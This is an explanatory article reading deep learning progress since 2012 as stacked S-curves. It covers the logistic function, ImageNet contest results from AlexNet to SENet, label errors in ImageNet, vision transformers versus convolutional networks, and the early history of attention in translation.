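# Deep learning since 2012 read as a series of S-curves

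## What an S-curve is and how to tell one from the next

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It has dominated the field since 2012, when such a network won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and chatbots, translation systems and code-writing software now depend on it. Progress since 2012 came first from convolutional networks for images, then from attention-based models for sequences such as sentences, and then from training one attention-based design, the transformer, at ever larger scale. Later gains came from instruction tuning with human feedback and, most recently, from test-time compute, where a system uses more computation on each answer.

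An S-curve is growth that starts slowly, speeds up, and then flattens towards a ceiling. Many people describe deep learning since 2012 as a stack of S-curves, in which each method follows its own curve and another is already climbing when the old one levels off, so overall progress continues. Published lists differ in how many curves they contain because the count depends on what makes a method separate, what "levelling off" means, and which quantities someone chose to plot.

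### Some machine-learning vocabulary

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs the network on examples, calculates the loss (a number for how wrong the output was), works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. This is called gradient descent, and all five methods above rely on networks trained this way.

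Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a long text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and certainty gives zero. Since nobody can predict text perfectly, the loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows exactly where it is.

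Compute is the amount of calculation, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A benchmark is a fixed test, such as a set of exam questions or labelled photographs, that researchers use to compare systems, usually by the percentage of items each one gets right.

### Where the idea comes from

Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, brought the technology S-curve into management teaching. His book *Innovation* (1986) related a technology's performance to the effort put into improving it. According to the summary of his argument in *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020), early effort produces little improvement because researchers are still learning and many of their experiments fail. Then firms start to apply what they have learnt, and each unit of research yields much more. Eventually the technology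 nears a physical or architectural limit and the gains shrink.

A standard teaching example is phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical used in softer plastics. According to Murray's (2008) MIT lecture course, *Managing Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, scientists at Allied, Monsanto, Chevron and other firms spent some 100 man-years between 1940 and 1958 on better ways of making it from naphthalene, and performance improved steadily. Another 70 man-years between 1958 and 1972 brought limited progress, which eventually stopped. A rival raw material, orthoxylene, could yield 1.4 pounds of product per pound, compared with 1.2 for naphthalene, but it cost about 20% more until the early 1960s, when advances in oil refining increased the supply. The second curve therefore took off when orthoxylene became cheap, which had little to do with how far naphthalene chemistry had progressed.

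Gans and colleagues see a paradox in Foster's scheme. If the S-curve is a fact about the technology, managers can only follow it, yet the explanation for its shape depends on managers choosing to explore first and exploit later. They compare two electric-car companies that both bet on lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place took the batteries as they were and built stations for swapping them. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla kept developing the batteries, whose cost fell 90% between 2010 and 2018. Gans and colleagues conclude that one technology has a range of possible curves, and that a company's strategy determines which one it follows. A flat stretch on a chart may therefore reflect a decision to spend the money elsewhere.

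Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested the framework on disk drives in two 1992 papers. He charted the average recording density of all drive models introduced worldwide between 1970 and 1989. Murray reports that against calendar time, density grew a steady 34% a year (roughly 260-fold over 19 years), with no visible S-curve. Against engineering effort, density curved upwards, so each unit of effort brought more improvement than the one before. IBM tended to switch to new components without moving far up any one curve, while HP got more improvement out of the components it had, so the point at which a component looked mature depended partly on which firm was working on it.

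*Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (Christensen, 1992) found that newcomers had an advantage over established firms when the innovation was architectural, meaning a new arrangement of parts, but not when it was a new component. Either kind of change can start a new S-curve.

In 2005, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis looked for single S-curves in long performance records and found irregular steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by a jump. In their account of lighting, gas discharge stagnated for many years and fell behind arc discharge, which improved every few years. An observer at that point could have concluded that gas discharge had reached its limit, but after almost 20 years a large improvement put it back in the lead.

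With two co-authors, they then used the finding to build a forecasting model, Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat for an irregular time and then rises by an irregular amount (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*). They tested it against eight other models, including the logistic function and two other S-shaped formulas, on 25 technologies in six markets, and it predicted better than the traditional methods. Jumps and waits are perhaps to be expected in such records, since the best available product changes only when somebody releases a better one. The test also tracked performance over time, whereas Foster plotted it against effort, so the result is stronger evidence against forecasting with S-curves than against Foster's explanation of why returns rise and fall. Murray, who still teaches the S-curve, tells students that it is "not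 a magic forecasting tool".

### The logistic function

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is performance at time t, and L is the ceiling that performance approaches but never reaches. The number k sets the steepness, and exp is the exponential function. Growth is fastest at the midpoint t0, when performance is half of L and the slope is kL/4.

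Suppose a method's score on a benchmark follows this formula with L = 100%, k = 1.5 per year and t0 = 3 years.

| Year | Percent correct | Percent wrong | Factor by which errors fell that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1 | 98.9 | |
| 1 | 4.7 | 95.3 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 81.8 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 81.8 | 18.2 | 2.74 |
| 5 | 95.3 | 4.7 | 3.85 |
| 6 | 98.9 | 1.1 | 4.32 |

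We can measure how long the climb takes by the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, L. Performance reaches 10% of L when exp(−k(t − t0)) equals 9, and 90% when it equals 1/9. The climb therefore takes 2 × ln 9 / k, or about 4.4/k. With k = 1.5 per year, that is 2.9 years.

Estimating L before the curve bends is much harder. Far below the ceiling, a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential, and an exponential gives no information about where growth will stop. For example, two curves on an open-ended measure of performance could both start at 1 with k = 1 per year, but one could have a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000.

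| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 6.95 | 7.34 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 51.8 |
| 6 | 80.3 | 288 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 957 |

After two years the curves differ by under 6%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. Worse, the growth rate k is also unknown. Raising it from 1 to 1.03 on the low curve makes the two agree to three figures at year two, although their ceilings differ tenfold. The curves begin to separate clearly only around year four, shortly before the low curve reaches its midpoint at 4.6 years.

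Early data give a reasonably good estimate of the growth rate, but small errors in it compound. Sood and colleagues use the example of Moore's law, the rule of thumb about the growth of chip performance, which is quoted in two versions. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months gives a hundredfold gain, while doubling every year gives more than a thousandfold gain.

Real curves also need not be symmetrical. The logistic function levels off at the same pace as it took off, but the Gompertz function, another common S-shape, grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling and then takes longer to level off. A forecaster who assumes the logistic shape is also assuming symmetry, which no one can check from early data.

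### What goes on the axes

MIT teachers who assigned Foster's chapter, in *The Evolution of Markets and Patterns of Technology*, asked students how they would choose what to plot on the vertical axis. That choice can determine whether an AI method looks exhausted.

In the benchmark example, percent correct rises by only 3.6 points in the last year of the table, and most people would call the curve flat. But errors fell by a factor of 4.3 that year, the biggest proportional improvement of the whole period. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the error line bends downwards at first and then descends in a nearly straight line without flattening. Both charts are accurate. Percent correct is the better guide for a user who needs the system to be right most of the time, but the error rate probably matters more if someone has to check every answer for errors.

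A benchmark score can climb steeply while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a benchmark counts a ten-token answer as correct only if all ten tokens are right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, answers about 11% of such questions correctly. At 0.9 it answers 35%, and at 0.97 it answers 74%. The loss on those tokens meanwhile falls from 0.22 to 0.11 to 0.03. Someone who saw only the benchmark might mistake the climb for the take-off of a new method.

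The horizontal axis matters as much. The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve* allows it to be time, resource investment "or similar", but these are not interchangeable. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate by a fifth, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute give error rates of 50%, 40%, 32% and 25.6%. On an ordinary compute axis the line goes almost flat, because going from 100 to 1,000 units lowers the error rate by only 6.4 points, while going from 1 to 10 lowers it by 10. With both axes logarithmic, the line is straight. On a calendar axis, the shape depends on budgets. If compute grows tenfold every two years, the error rate falls by a fifth every two years and the chart shows steady progress. If budgets freeze, the chart goes flat at once, even though the relation between compute and error has not changed.

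The starting date can also mislead. Approvals of new drugs in the United States appeared to slump after the mid-1990s, and executives and analysts talked of a productivity crisis. Murray points out that regulators had just cleared a backlog, so the mid-1990s peak was unusual and the decline may have been a return to the long-run trend.

### Stacked curves, gaps and spacing

S-curves can be "stacked" in two ways. In one, a new technology competes with the old one on the same measure, as orthoxylene did with naphthalene, and overall progress follows whichever curve is higher at the time. In the other, the new method builds on the old one, and total performance is a sum of logistic curves, each with its own L, k and t0. Much of deep learning looks additive. Instruction tuning, for example, starts from a model that has already been through pretraining, the first and usually largest training stage.

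Adding S-curves together can also hide them. In a long series of identical, evenly spaced logistic curves, each with a 10%-to-90% rise of 2.9 years as in the benchmark example, the shape of the total depends on the spacing. If a new curve starts every 5.9 years, twice the rise time, the total looks like a staircase, and growth on the flat stretches is about a tenth of its peak rate. With a new curve every 2.9 years, the fastest growth is only about 1.5 times the slowest. With one every 1.5 years, the growth rate varies by under 1%, and the total is in practice a straight line. A smooth overall trend could therefore be a stack of S-curves or contain none at all, and an observer cannot tell which from the total alone.

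Spacing is the time between the take-offs of two successive curves, and the gap is the time between the flattening of one curve and the take-off of the next. In the phthalic anhydride case, naphthalene flattened in about 1958 and orthoxylene became competitive in the early 1960s. The gap was therefore a few years, while the spacing, counting from 1940, was about two decades. The gap is negative when the new method takes off before the old one has flattened. Claims that breakthroughs arrive every few years are usually about spacing, but whether progress stalled in between depends on the gap.

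### Telling one curve from the next

To count as a curve of its own, a method should introduce a new input that people can increase to get more performance, such as a new kind of data or a new place to use compute. This condition is necessary but rather weak, so it also matters whether the old method could have matched the new one with the same resources. If it could, the gain came mostly from the extra resources. Classification schemes alone do not settle whether a method starts a new curve. The scheme that Murray teaches separates innovations that change the components, the way they fit together, or both, and she counts all three as new S-curves, though a stricter rule would count fewer.

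The counterfactual is hard to answer because old methods usually keep improving. Historians of technology describe a "sailing-ship effect", named after the nineteenth-century contest between sail and steam, in which an established technology improves in a burst once a rival threatens it. A comparison made when the new method first wins will therefore understate what the old one could still do. A comparison made years later can overstate it, since the old method may by then include ideas from the new one.

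A method can be saturated in any of three senses without being saturated in the others. First, the benchmark may be at its ceiling, because systems score close to 100% or close to the highest score that the test's own faulty answers permit. This is a limit of the test and is only weak evidence about the method. Second, the input may have run out, for example because there is no more suitable data to collect or no larger cluster of chips to rent. Third, the input may still be available, but each further gain requires much more of it than the last, as it did for the naphthalene chemists after 1958. In this third case the curve has no set end date, and it ends when somebody decides that the next gain is not worth the input it requires.

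The refusal to keep investing in a method often depends on the alternatives, as Gans and colleagues argue about strategy. Researchers may leave a method that is still improving because another one improves faster per dollar. On a chart, this is hard to distinguish from a method reaching its limit. It helps to know whether anyone kept scaling the old method after most researchers left it, and what results they got.

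A smaller difficulty is dating the next curve, because a method's invention, first clear win and wide adoption can be years apart. In Murray's history of the disposable diaper, superabsorbent polymer appears in patents by 1966 but in products only in 1974. Using the patent date instead of the product date would change the gap between curves by eight years. Whole curves in deep learning may be shorter than that, so much smaller differences can change the answer. Take-off here means the start of rapid gains, which usually comes after the invention and may come before most people notice.

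## Convolutional networks for image recognition, 2012 to 2017

Companies were using deep convolutional networks commercially by the late 1990s, as Smith, Brock and colleagues recall in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), but rapid gains on ordinary photographs began only in 2012. Most of the evidence for this S-curve comes from one contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017.

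### How a convolutional network works

A digital photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, is stored as 150,528 numbers. If each unit in a network's first layer had its own parameter for every number, a layer of 1,000 units would need about 150 million parameters. The layer would also have to learn separately to recognize a cat's ear in the top left corner and in the bottom right.

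A convolutional layer uses small filters. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels has 27 weights (nine positions times three colours) plus one constant. The computer places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the colour value underneath, and adds up the products and the constant. It repeats this one pixel along until the filter has covered the image. The totals form a grid called a feature map, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge or a green blob. Because the same weights apply at every position, a layer of 64 such filters has only 1,792 parameters, and a filter that responds to an edge in one corner responds to it everywhere. Gradient descent sets the weights, so nobody has to choose the patterns.

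After each convolution, these networks usually set all negative values to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this between layers, a stack of any depth would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

Pooling then shrinks the feature maps. The common version keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the width and height. The smaller maps reduce the computation in later layers. They also lose some detail about exact position, so small shifts of the object matter less.

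Depth lets simple patterns combine into complex ones. When every layer uses 3 by 3 filters, a filter in the second layer covers a 5 by 5 patch of the original image and one in the third covers 7 by 7. Pooling makes the patches grow faster. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, middle layers to textures and parts such as wheels or eyes, and late layers to whole objects. The last layer scores each category the network was trained to recognise.

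### What it replaced

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest and its first five years. Entrants received about 1.2 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored their systems on 100,000 test photographs whose labels they kept secret. A system could name five categories per photograph, and its top-5 error is the percentage of photographs for which none of the five matches the label. The top-1 error allows only one guess.

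The winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features. The 2010 winner, a team led by the electronics company NEC, used SIFT, which summarises the directions in which brightness changes around a point, and local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours. Further hand-built steps turned thousands of these local descriptions into a long list of numbers for each photograph. A linear classifier then learned from the labels by finding a weighted sum of the numbers that separated one category from the rest. The 2011 winner, Xerox's European research centre, used a different summary but also finished with linear classifiers.

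When people designed the image descriptions by hand, labelled photographs could improve only the classifier that used them. A convolutional network learns the descriptions and the classifier together, so more labelled images and more compute can improve every stage. This change makes it plausible to treat convolutional networks as a separate S-curve.

### The winners and what each added

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) | Fall from previous year (%) |
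| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2 | |
| 2011 | Xerox (hand-designed features) | 25.8 | 9 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 | 36 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 29 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 43 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 47 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | 16 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 | 25 |

The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, those for 2015 and 2017 from the winners' papers, and the one for 2016 from ImageNet's results page for that year. After rounding, all eight agree with the chart in ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017). Some sources give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, but that figure belongs to a second entry that used extra training data. The organisers changed some categories in 2011 and 2012, so the first two rows are slightly less comparable with the rest.

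AlexNet, the 2012 entry by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, had eight layers of weights and 60 million parameters, and took raw pixel values as its input. Two techniques made a network of this size practical. Its designers trained it on graphics processors, which perform many multiplications at once, and used dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage the network from memorising its examples. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo system with hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%.

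Within a year, the vast majority of entrants had switched to convolutional networks. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. Clarifai won by averaging the outputs of several large networks.

The two leading entries of 2014 used deeper networks. VGG, from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, stacked up to 19 layers of weights, mostly with 3 by 3 filters. Three such filters in sequence cover the same area as one 7 by 7 filter but need 27 weights per pair of input and output maps instead of 49, and they allow two more non-linear steps. VGG came second in classification with a 7.3% error rate. Google's GoogLeNet won with filters of several sizes side by side, and it limited computation by first reducing the number of feature maps. For example, applying 64 filters of size 5 by 5 to 256 maps takes 409,600 multiplications at each position. Compressing the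 256 maps to 32 first cuts the total to about 59,000.

More depth then stopped helping. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, and the deeper one had a higher top-1 error, 28.54% against 27.94%. Overfitting could not explain this, since the 34-layer network also had a higher error on its training images. A lack of capacity could not explain it either, because the trained 18-layer network could be extended with 16 layers that pass their input through unchanged, giving a 34-layer network that does exactly as well. A better solution therefore existed, and gradient descent had failed to find it.

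Their remedy was the skip connection, a path that carries a block's input x around its layers and adds it to their output, so that the block computes

y = F(x) + x

where F is whatever the layers inside the block compute. A block that should change nothing now only has to push F towards zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce x through several layers. Useful blocks learn a correction to x. The connection adds no parameters and almost no computation. With it, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network hardly changed (27.88%).

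Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients caused the problem they had found in plain networks, those without skip connections. Gradients vanish when the training signal shrinks to nothing on its way back through many layers, and many explanations of skip connections say that they cure this. But the plain networks already used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, and the researchers checked that the gradients stayed at a healthy size. They suspected extremely slow convergence instead and left the question open. Skip connections worked at 152 layers, and a combination of several networks that used them won the 2015 contest. The 152-layer network also needed less computation per image than the 19-layer VGG, 11.3 billion multiply-adds against 19.6 billion.

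SENet, the last winner, changed how a network weighs its feature maps, so that a photograph's overall content can strengthen some patterns and suppress others. According to the survey *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), its "squeeze" step averages each map over all positions into one number. The "excitation" step feeds these numbers through two small layers to get a weight for each map, and the network multiplies each map by its weight. The SENet paper, *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), reports an error rate of 2.251% for a small group of such networks. The best single network reached 4.47% on the validation images, compared with 6.7% for a 152-layer ResNet under the same test conditions.

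### How big a break AlexNet was

In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, measured the 2012 jump. It used the progress between 2010 and 2011 as the normal yearly trend and calculated how far ahead of that trend AlexNet was. The result depends on how one expresses the error.

| Measure | Progress 2010–2011 | Progress 2011–2012 | Years ahead of trend |
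| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 1 / error (error in percent) | 0.0033 | 0.022 | 6 |

Dividing the third column by the second gives the years of progress made in 2012, and subtracting the one year that passed gives the last column. AI Impacts favours the logarithm and the reciprocal because halving a 2% error rate is surely harder than going from 50% to 49%. All three results fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts treats as a large discontinuity. But the baseline is a single interval between two contests, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend entirely ambiguous. A slightly better winner in 2010 would have made AlexNet's lead look much larger.

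Comparing the 2012 entries with each other is probably more informative, because every team had the same training photographs. The best system with hand-designed features did no better than the 2011 winner. But the teams did not have the same compute, so part of AlexNet's lead of almost ten percentage points could have come from using graphics processors well.

In object detection, a harder task in which a system must also draw a box around each object, older methods could benefit from more data too, at least at the scale tested. The winner of the 2013 detection contest was a University of Amsterdam system built mainly on hand-designed colour descriptors, with a convolutional network used only to rescore its results. When the organisers enlarged the training set, the system's score rose by 3.7 points, from 22.6 to 26.3 out of 100. R-CNN, which used convolutional features throughout, gained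 3.1 points. Older methods still scored lower, however, and a convolutional system won the 2014 contest with 43.9.

### Did the method flatten, or the benchmark?

The winning error rate fell by a factor of 4.6 from 2012 to 2015, or about 40% a year, and by a factor of 1.6 from 2015 to 2017, or about 21% a year. On a chart of percent correct, the fastest year was 2012, with a gain of 9.4 points, and the gains in the last two years were 0.6 and 0.7 points. On a logarithmic chart of errors, the fastest year was 2015. Progress slows at the end on both charts. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the error rate would fall by at least the same proportion each year, so if this was an S-curve, its ceiling was below 100%.

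Some of the remaining errors were certainly due to faults in the test. Russakovsky and colleagues had a trained person label 1,500 test photographs, then inspected that person's mistakes and GoogLeNet's. In about 5 photographs, the official label was wrong. In 12 more, the person missed the official label because the photograph showed many objects with little sign of which one was meant. That suggests a minimum error of very roughly 1.1%, about half of SENet's error. With this minimum subtracted, error fell by about 46% a year up to 2015 and 32% a year afterwards, so the test's faults could explain part of the slowdown, though probably not all of it. The estimate is crude because it rests on 17 photographs, and because a network can avoid some of these errors by learning which of several objects ImageNet usually labels.

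One person who trained on 500 images had an error rate of 5.1%, and another who trained on only 100 had 12.0%. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020), five untrained volunteers had error rates between 11% and 26%, with a median of 19%. Judging by these small samples, networks became more accurate than untrained people in 2012 and than a trained person in 2015, and then continued to improve.

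By 2016 the top entries were also becoming too close to rank reliably. The first three teams that year had errors of 2.991%, 3.031% and 3.042%, but on 100,000 images, chance alone moves an error of 3% by about 0.1 percentage points either way. The organisers ended the competition in 2017, as they announced in ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017).

Researchers kept using ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, now mostly reporting top-1 accuracy. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for these photographs to find out whether the later gains were real. They pooled suggested labels from a varied set of models, asked five people to judge each one, and counted an answer as correct if it matched any label they kept.

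| Network | Accuracy on original labels (%) | Accuracy on new labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.36 | 62.88 |
| VGG-16 | 71.56 | 79.01 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.24 | 84.79 |
| BiT-L | 87.55 | 90.54 |
| Noisy Student | 88.38 | 90.55 |
| The original labels themselves | 100 | 90.02 |

Convolutional networks were still improving after 2017. Between ResNet-152 in 2015 and Noisy Student in 2019, top-1 error on ImageNet fell by almost half, or roughly 15% a year. Much of the gain in BiT-L and Noisy Student came from training on far more images than ImageNet contains. By 2020, both models' predictions also matched a new set of labels for ImageNet's validation images more often than the original labels did.

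But gains on the original labels had become a less reliable measure of progress. Among the weaker half of the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. Some of the difference arose because models exploited quirks in the original labels. For example, photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model that picked one of the correct answers at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time.

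These quirks come from how ImageNet's creators built the dataset. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that each photograph's proposed label came from a search query, and that paid annotators confirmed or rejected it without seeing the alternatives. In a sample of 10,000 photographs, they found that more than a fifth showed objects from several categories. In nearly a third of those, most people thought the official label did not describe the main object.

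The most thorough check came in 2026, when Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*) trained seven annotators at the Czech Technical University in Prague to relabel the whole ImageNet validation set with the help of model suggestions. They conclude that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs show more than one category. They traced one photograph, labeled a Saharan horned viper, to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake is a sidewinder, a North American species that looks almost identical.

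Their counts imply that, excluding photographs with no valid category, a classifier that always named a correct object could match the original label at most about 91.4% of the time. The best model they tested, EVA-02, matches it 91.3% of the time. Top-1 accuracy on the benchmark has therefore reached its ceiling, and a further rise would be evidence that models are learning the label errors.

This limit does not apply to the contest itself. SENet's top-5 error of 2.25% is far below 12%, so if the test photographs have faults at the same rate as the validation ones, its five guesses must have included the official label in at least four fifths of the cases where that label was wrong. With five guesses at a snake, a model can easily name both the viper and the sidewinder. Top-5 scoring therefore hid most of the label errors, which also explains why Russakovsky and colleagues, who inspected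 only missed answers, found so few.

Training efficiency also kept improving. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute it takes to train a network to AlexNet's level of accuracy. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. This shows that better designs kept arriving after the contest results had stopped changing much. It does not prove that the frontier advanced at the same speed, since AlexNet's accuracy was by then an easy target.

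The first of the three senses of saturation fits best, because the benchmark approached its ceiling from about 2015 on. Images and compute had not run out, and networks given more of both still improved, though each improvement required more resources than the last.

### Vision transformers

In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which drops convolution almost entirely. It cuts a photograph into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, using attention to share information between all the patches. Many researchers came to believe this design made better use of very large datasets. If they were right, it started a new S-curve in vision.

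Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubted that convolutional networks fall behind vision transformers on very large datasets, because most studies had compared transformers with old ResNets and the strongest transformers had been trained with far more compute. They took NFNet, a purely convolutional design published around the same time as the vision transformer, and trained it unchanged on about 4 billion labelled images. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, briefly continuing its training on the contest's own images.

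| Model | Type | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Pretraining compute (thousand TPU-v4 core hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.4 | 110 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2 | 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3 | 130 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45 | 280 |

The compute figures for the transformers are Smith and colleagues' estimates. Without the extra images, the best NFNet had reached 86.8%. Training runs ranged from 400 to 110,000 core hours on the TPU-v4, a Google chip for machine learning. Across that range, the NFNets' loss on held-out images from the large dataset fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, as it does for language models. The loss had not levelled off, but each further cut of the same proportion required multiplying the compute by the same factor.

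The similar scores of NFNet and the transformers may not mean that the designs are equally good. NFNet suits the TPU-v4 particularly well and runs less efficiently on other chips. The transformers trained on a slightly different and smaller collection of about 3 billion images. ViT-G/14 used 2.5 times the compute of NFNet and scored 0.05 points more. All four scores are also within about a point of the maximum that faulty labels allow, so even a real difference between designs would be hard to detect. A test with more room for improvement would compare them more fairly.

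Still, anyone who counts the vision transformer as a separate curve in image classification has to justify doing so, because convolutional networks matched it when they got similar resources. Nobody managed to match convolutional networks with hand-designed features. The practical case for transformers is that similar components can serve several kinds of data, as Smith and colleagues concede. A company that already trains transformers on text can process images with much of the same machinery.

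### Vision systems in 2025 and 2026

That advantage seems to have mattered more than ImageNet scores. By 2023, Smith and colleagues were describing convolutional networks as increasingly displaced, and the models that Volkov and colleagues chose to test in 2026 roughly show what came next. Three of them, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, are multimodal language models, which take images and text together. The SigLIP models use vision transformers and learned by matching images with captions. EVA-02 is also a vision transformer. The only clearly convolutional models are two EfficientNets, the newer from 2021.

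Convolutional networks still do well on ImageNet. On the corrected labels, EfficientNet-L2, the network behind Noisy Student, scores 90.5%, close to EVA-02's 91.4%. GPT-5.4, a far more general system that nobody specialised for these 1,000 categories, scores 77.6%. Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by 0.05, which fits the suspicion that specialised classifiers had partly learned ImageNet's mistakes.

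Other tests favour the newer systems. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each photograph tightly around a single object, accuracy fell by 33.5 points for EVA-02 and 31.4 for EfficientNet-L2, but by 15.7 for Gemma 4. On photographs where identifying the object requires reading text, GPT-5.4 did 9.5 points better than on single-label photographs overall, while the newer EfficientNet did 6.7 points worse.

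## Attention-based sequence models, 2014 to 2018

Researchers could resize every ImageNet photograph to the same dimensions, but sentences vary in length and their meaning depends on word order. Networks for language therefore developed separately from convolutional networks for vision. Researchers compared language networks mainly on automatic translation. In 2014 attention gave these networks access to every word of the source sentence, and in 2017 the transformer removed the word-by-word processing that had slowed their training.

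### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and after each token it computes a new one:

h_t = f(x_t, h_(t−1))

Here x_t is token t, written as a list of numbers, h_(t−1) is the hidden state before that token, and f is a small network. Because f uses the same parameters at every step, it can process a sentence of any length.

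Such networks are hard to train on long sentences because their gradients vanish. If each step multiplies the training signal by 0.9 on its way back, only about 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which adds a second list of numbers called the cell:

c_t = (forget gate) × c_(t−1) + (input gate) × (new content)

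The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token and the previous hidden state. A third gate controls how much of the cell goes into the new hidden state. When the forget gate is close to 1, the cell's contents and the training signal pass through many steps almost unchanged. ResNet's skip connections, introduced 18 years after the LSTM, rely on a similar addition.

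### Attention and the one-vector bottleneck

In 2014 several researchers built translation systems from two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the source sentence and condenses it into one vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same however long the sentence is. The decoder produces the translation token by token from that vector and the tokens it has already produced.

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that neural translation systems did badly on long sentences because they compressed each sentence into a single fixed-length vector. One of their English test sentences defines an "admitting privilege" as a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, based on his status as a health care worker there. A single-vector system with 1,000 hidden units translated the first half correctly into French,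 but ended with a phrase meaning "depending on his state of health".

Their system keeps the encoder's hidden states for all the source words, h_1 to h_n. Before producing output word i, a small network gives each source word j a score for how relevant it is at that point. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The decoder then receives the weighted sum

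c_i = α_i1 h_1 + α_i2 h_2 + … + α_in h_n

where α_ij is the weight of source word j. This is attention. The decoder gets a new vector for every output word, so no single vector has to hold the whole sentence. Gradient descent trains the scoring network together with everything else, and nobody has to mark which French word corresponds to which English one. When the system translated "European Economic Area", it put the most weight on "Area" while producing "zone", and then moved backwards through the other two words.

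Researchers measure translation quality with BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human translation. It calculates the share of single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs in the output that also occur in the human translation, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the output is too short. If the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the system produces "the cat sat on a mat", the shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and the score is 54 out of 100, although only one word differs. Researchers compute the shares over a whole test set, but a good translation can still score far below 100 because it uses different words from the human translation.

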